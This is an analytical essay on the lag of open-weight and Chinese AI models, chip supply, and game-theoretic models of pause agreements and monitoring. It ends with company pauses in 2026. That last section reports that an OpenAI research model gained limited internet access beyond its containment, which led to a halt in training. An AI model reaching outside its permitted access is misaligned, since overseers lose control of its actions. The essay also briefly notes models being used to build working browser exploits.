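Open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had reported a similar lag for the earlier GLM-5.2. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight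 models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

The lag between countries is different from the lag between open and closed models, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. That average covers a longer period than the four-month figure for open-weight models, so the two are not directly comparable.

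The measured lag also depends on the test. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and Epoch thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to the public ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on Epoch's index. On an index weighted towards coding and office-style tasks, the lag was under two months. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch keeps mostly private, Kimi K3 was still behind an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

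All these comparisons leave out models that outsiders cannot test, so the true gap is larger than the measured one. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and the public could not use it even after the announcement. If the leading companies' private models are three months ahead of their public ones, a follower four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the private one. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than anything they had released, so the hidden part of the gap may have grown since the spring. But a hidden lead does not give hospitals or software makers more warning, since they cannot prepare for an ability they have not heard of.

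These lags are also measured backwards, from where the followers are now to when the leaders were there, whereas Toner's adaptation buffer is measured forwards from a capability's first appearance. The two differ whenever one group is improving faster than the other. scaling01 projected that the two fastest-improving Chinese companies would reach Mythos Preview's overall score in the last days of December 2026, about 8.6 and 8.8 months after its announcement. The uncertainty ranged from 6.6 to 12.5 months.

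### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Once followers reach a capability, it keeps getting cheaper, but estimates of how fast vary widely. In its July tests, AISI compared the cost of using different models for hacking tasks that they could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 a task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, or about 45 times less. But between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, released four months later, the cost fell only from $15.17 to $6.12, a factor of 2.5. An attacker with 1,000 such tasks would have saved about $12,200 by waiting in the first case and about $9,000 in the second.

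Some of the fall in price may reflect thinner profit margins rather than lower costs. DeepSeek's model was also weaker than Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks, so the 45-fold fall applies only to work that both models could do reliably.

The computation needed for training matters more for a halt, because a limit on it is useless once a dangerous model can be trained within that limit. Scher and his co-authors at MIRI assumed that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Some of Epoch AI's estimates imply a much faster fall. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later, took 5.8 × 10^24 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, well within the margin of error. Kimi used 11 times less computation, whereas a threefold annual fall would have predicted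 1.7 times less. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and Kimi's developer may have saved computation by training it on American models' answers.

The difference greatly affects how long MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would hold. If we start from GPT-5's training compute and divide by three each year, a model of that ability would fit under the ceiling after 3.8 years, in mid-2029. If we start from Kimi K2.5's, it would fit after 1.6 years, by the autumn of 2027. GPT-5 doesn't need to be banned, but the same arithmetic would apply to a model that did.

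The amount of hardware needed to run a model of a given ability also falls over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year or less before. By October 2026 its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A limit on future training would not have prevented this, because the model's weights were already public.

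### Whether chips can hold the line

The leaders' advantage in chips is much larger than their advantage in models. TSMC and ASML are the best-known chokepoints, but in 2026 the tightest limit on Chinese chip production is memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output can do as much arithmetic as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power.

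Even this output relies on foreign parts. By Epoch's estimate, about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use foreign memory that it stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling probably won't be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. If it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get at home in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's processors would also remain a problem, because SMIC, which makes them, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. Epoch expects SMIC to fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC until at least 2030.

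According to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, the company has put off selling its AI chips globally because Chinese customers want more than Huawei can make. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia, about half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch expects Huawei to make this year. DeepSeek plans to use them to run models, not train them.

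Data centres show the same imbalance. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

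China has bigger sites than Horinger, and others are growing faster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data centre, possibly used by ByteDance, that already has 123,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 388,000 in 2027, about a third of Colossus 2's present size. Z.ai has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips, and part of it is running, according to James's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026). If its chips were as efficient as Horinger's, the whole site could hold up to about 480,000 H100-equivalents. China can therefore build large clusters without Nvidia, but it can't yet build many.

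The US government could also give away much of this advantage. According to a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysis, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sale would supply more than three times the computing power Epoch expects from Huawei this year. Chinese companies can also rent chips remotely instead of importing them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that US rules don't limit how much computing a customer may rent this way, including on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese developers rent.

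The export controls have therefore left China short of chips, but its models are not far behind. Imported and rented chips explain part of this, and learning from American models probably explains some of the rest. The shortage limits how many large experiments Chinese companies can run at once and how many customers they can serve more than it limits the quality of their models. It would also make an agreement to halt frontier training easier to monitor, since inspectors would have fewer suppliers and large sites to watch.

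### Stopping while a rival continues

Scher and his co-authors estimated that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

A follower slows down as it catches up with a leader that has paused, because it advances partly by copying and has less and less left to copy. Suppose the leader halts 120 units ahead of a follower that has been advancing 20 units a month, 16 through copying and four through its own research. If copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, it adds only eight units a month once the gap has halved and almost nothing near the end, when the follower advances at little more than the four units a month from its own research.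 Catching up therefore takes longer than the six months it would take at a constant 20 units a month.

In this simplified version, the catch-up time in months is ln(1 + c/r)/d, where c is the follower's initial monthly progress from copying, r is its monthly progress from research, and d is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. With c = 16, r = 4 and d = 16/120, the follower catches up in about 12.1 months.

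Gan's 12 months is an assumption taken, like the six-month lag, from the AI Futures Project. Gan calculated how much of the follower's initial progress would have to come from copying for the two figures to be consistent, and the full model gave 81%. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, as Scher and his co-authors expect. One that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. The choice between six and 12 months therefore depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from American work. Their shortage of chips makes a large share plausible, but nobody has measured it directly.

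A leading country could also slow down without stopping, but Gan's results suggest that the AI Futures Project's favourite rule for doing this could increase the risk. In the project's pessimistic scenario, two countries racing at full speed have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance falls to 41% if the leader makes its companies spend 5% of their computing power on capability research and 25% on safety, as in one of the project's proposals, even with the other country still racing. But it rises to 97% under the version of the favourite rule that Gan tested, a cap on monthly risk, and to 87% if companies have to do research with older models.

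Both of these rules slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable. This gives the follower time to catch up at the most dangerous stage, so the world has two projects at that stage instead of one. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. The percentages depend on the scenario, but a rule that makes one country safer could still make the world more dangerous if its rival doesn't slow down.

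### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same. Either can still cheat, and cheating gets easier with time because both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause. A follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waited a year to start, it would have four times as much computing power and need only 8.6 months. If it waited two years, it would need 5.7 months, leaving the leader less than half as long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

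Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating and whether both countries would be willing to pay for it. In the example, each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. If a country is caught cheating in time, the open race resumes. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught reaches about 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

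As the time available for discovery shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive to keep the chance of discovery at 32%. But an agreement is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, they reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when a cheat needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than they gain from the agreement.

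If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 31.8. The calculation stops applying then because Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before everyone restarted. It does not predict that the agreement would collapse at that point. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. The 18.9 months would fall to 10.9 if there were a two-month delay between discovering a cheat and restarting, or if computing power doubled every three months instead of six.

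These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values and the price of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, which is hard to believe given Arnold's examples of misread intelligence. It also treats passing the leader's frozen frontier as a decisive win for a follower, even though in Gan's simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first.

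A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating a bad bet for a government with these values, but a government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which would cost about three and a half times the most that either country would pay. MIRI's authors, who think a single hidden project could kill everyone, would want at least that much monitoring. To get it, they would have to persuade governments that the agreement is worth far more than Gan assumes.

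Fear of catastrophe can also weaken a pause. If a race were as dangerous as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused, because racing would probably destroy both. The rival would know this, so the threat to resume racing would not deter it from cheating. In Gan's model, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. At the assumed price of monitoring, the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

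Gan treats the growth of computing power as fixed, but an agreement could also stop its members from adding chips. That would remove the hardware cause of the shrinking window, though better methods would keep shortening it unless governments policed research too. Gan suggests a milder remedy, in which the parties also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let each other check. That makes the agreement more valuable to both and extends it from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

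The safety benefit of a pause is even less certain than how long it can last. In Gan's scenario, a two-year pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. This assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced AI somehow makes the other's project harmless. If both projects run to completion instead, the pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 79%.

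### What the companies' own pauses achieved

No two countries have tried any of this, but two companies paused some of their work in 2026. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because one of its research models had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed after repairing its containment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

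Anthropic's pause was a precaution. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, but it has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse.

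Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in their reply to Amodei that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. An effect this small is plausible, because Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas while the big run waits, and its competitors have not stopped. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes the next model safer or harder to steal. A pause would postpone dangerous AI by close to its own length only if it covered research as well as training runs and every company near the frontier joined.
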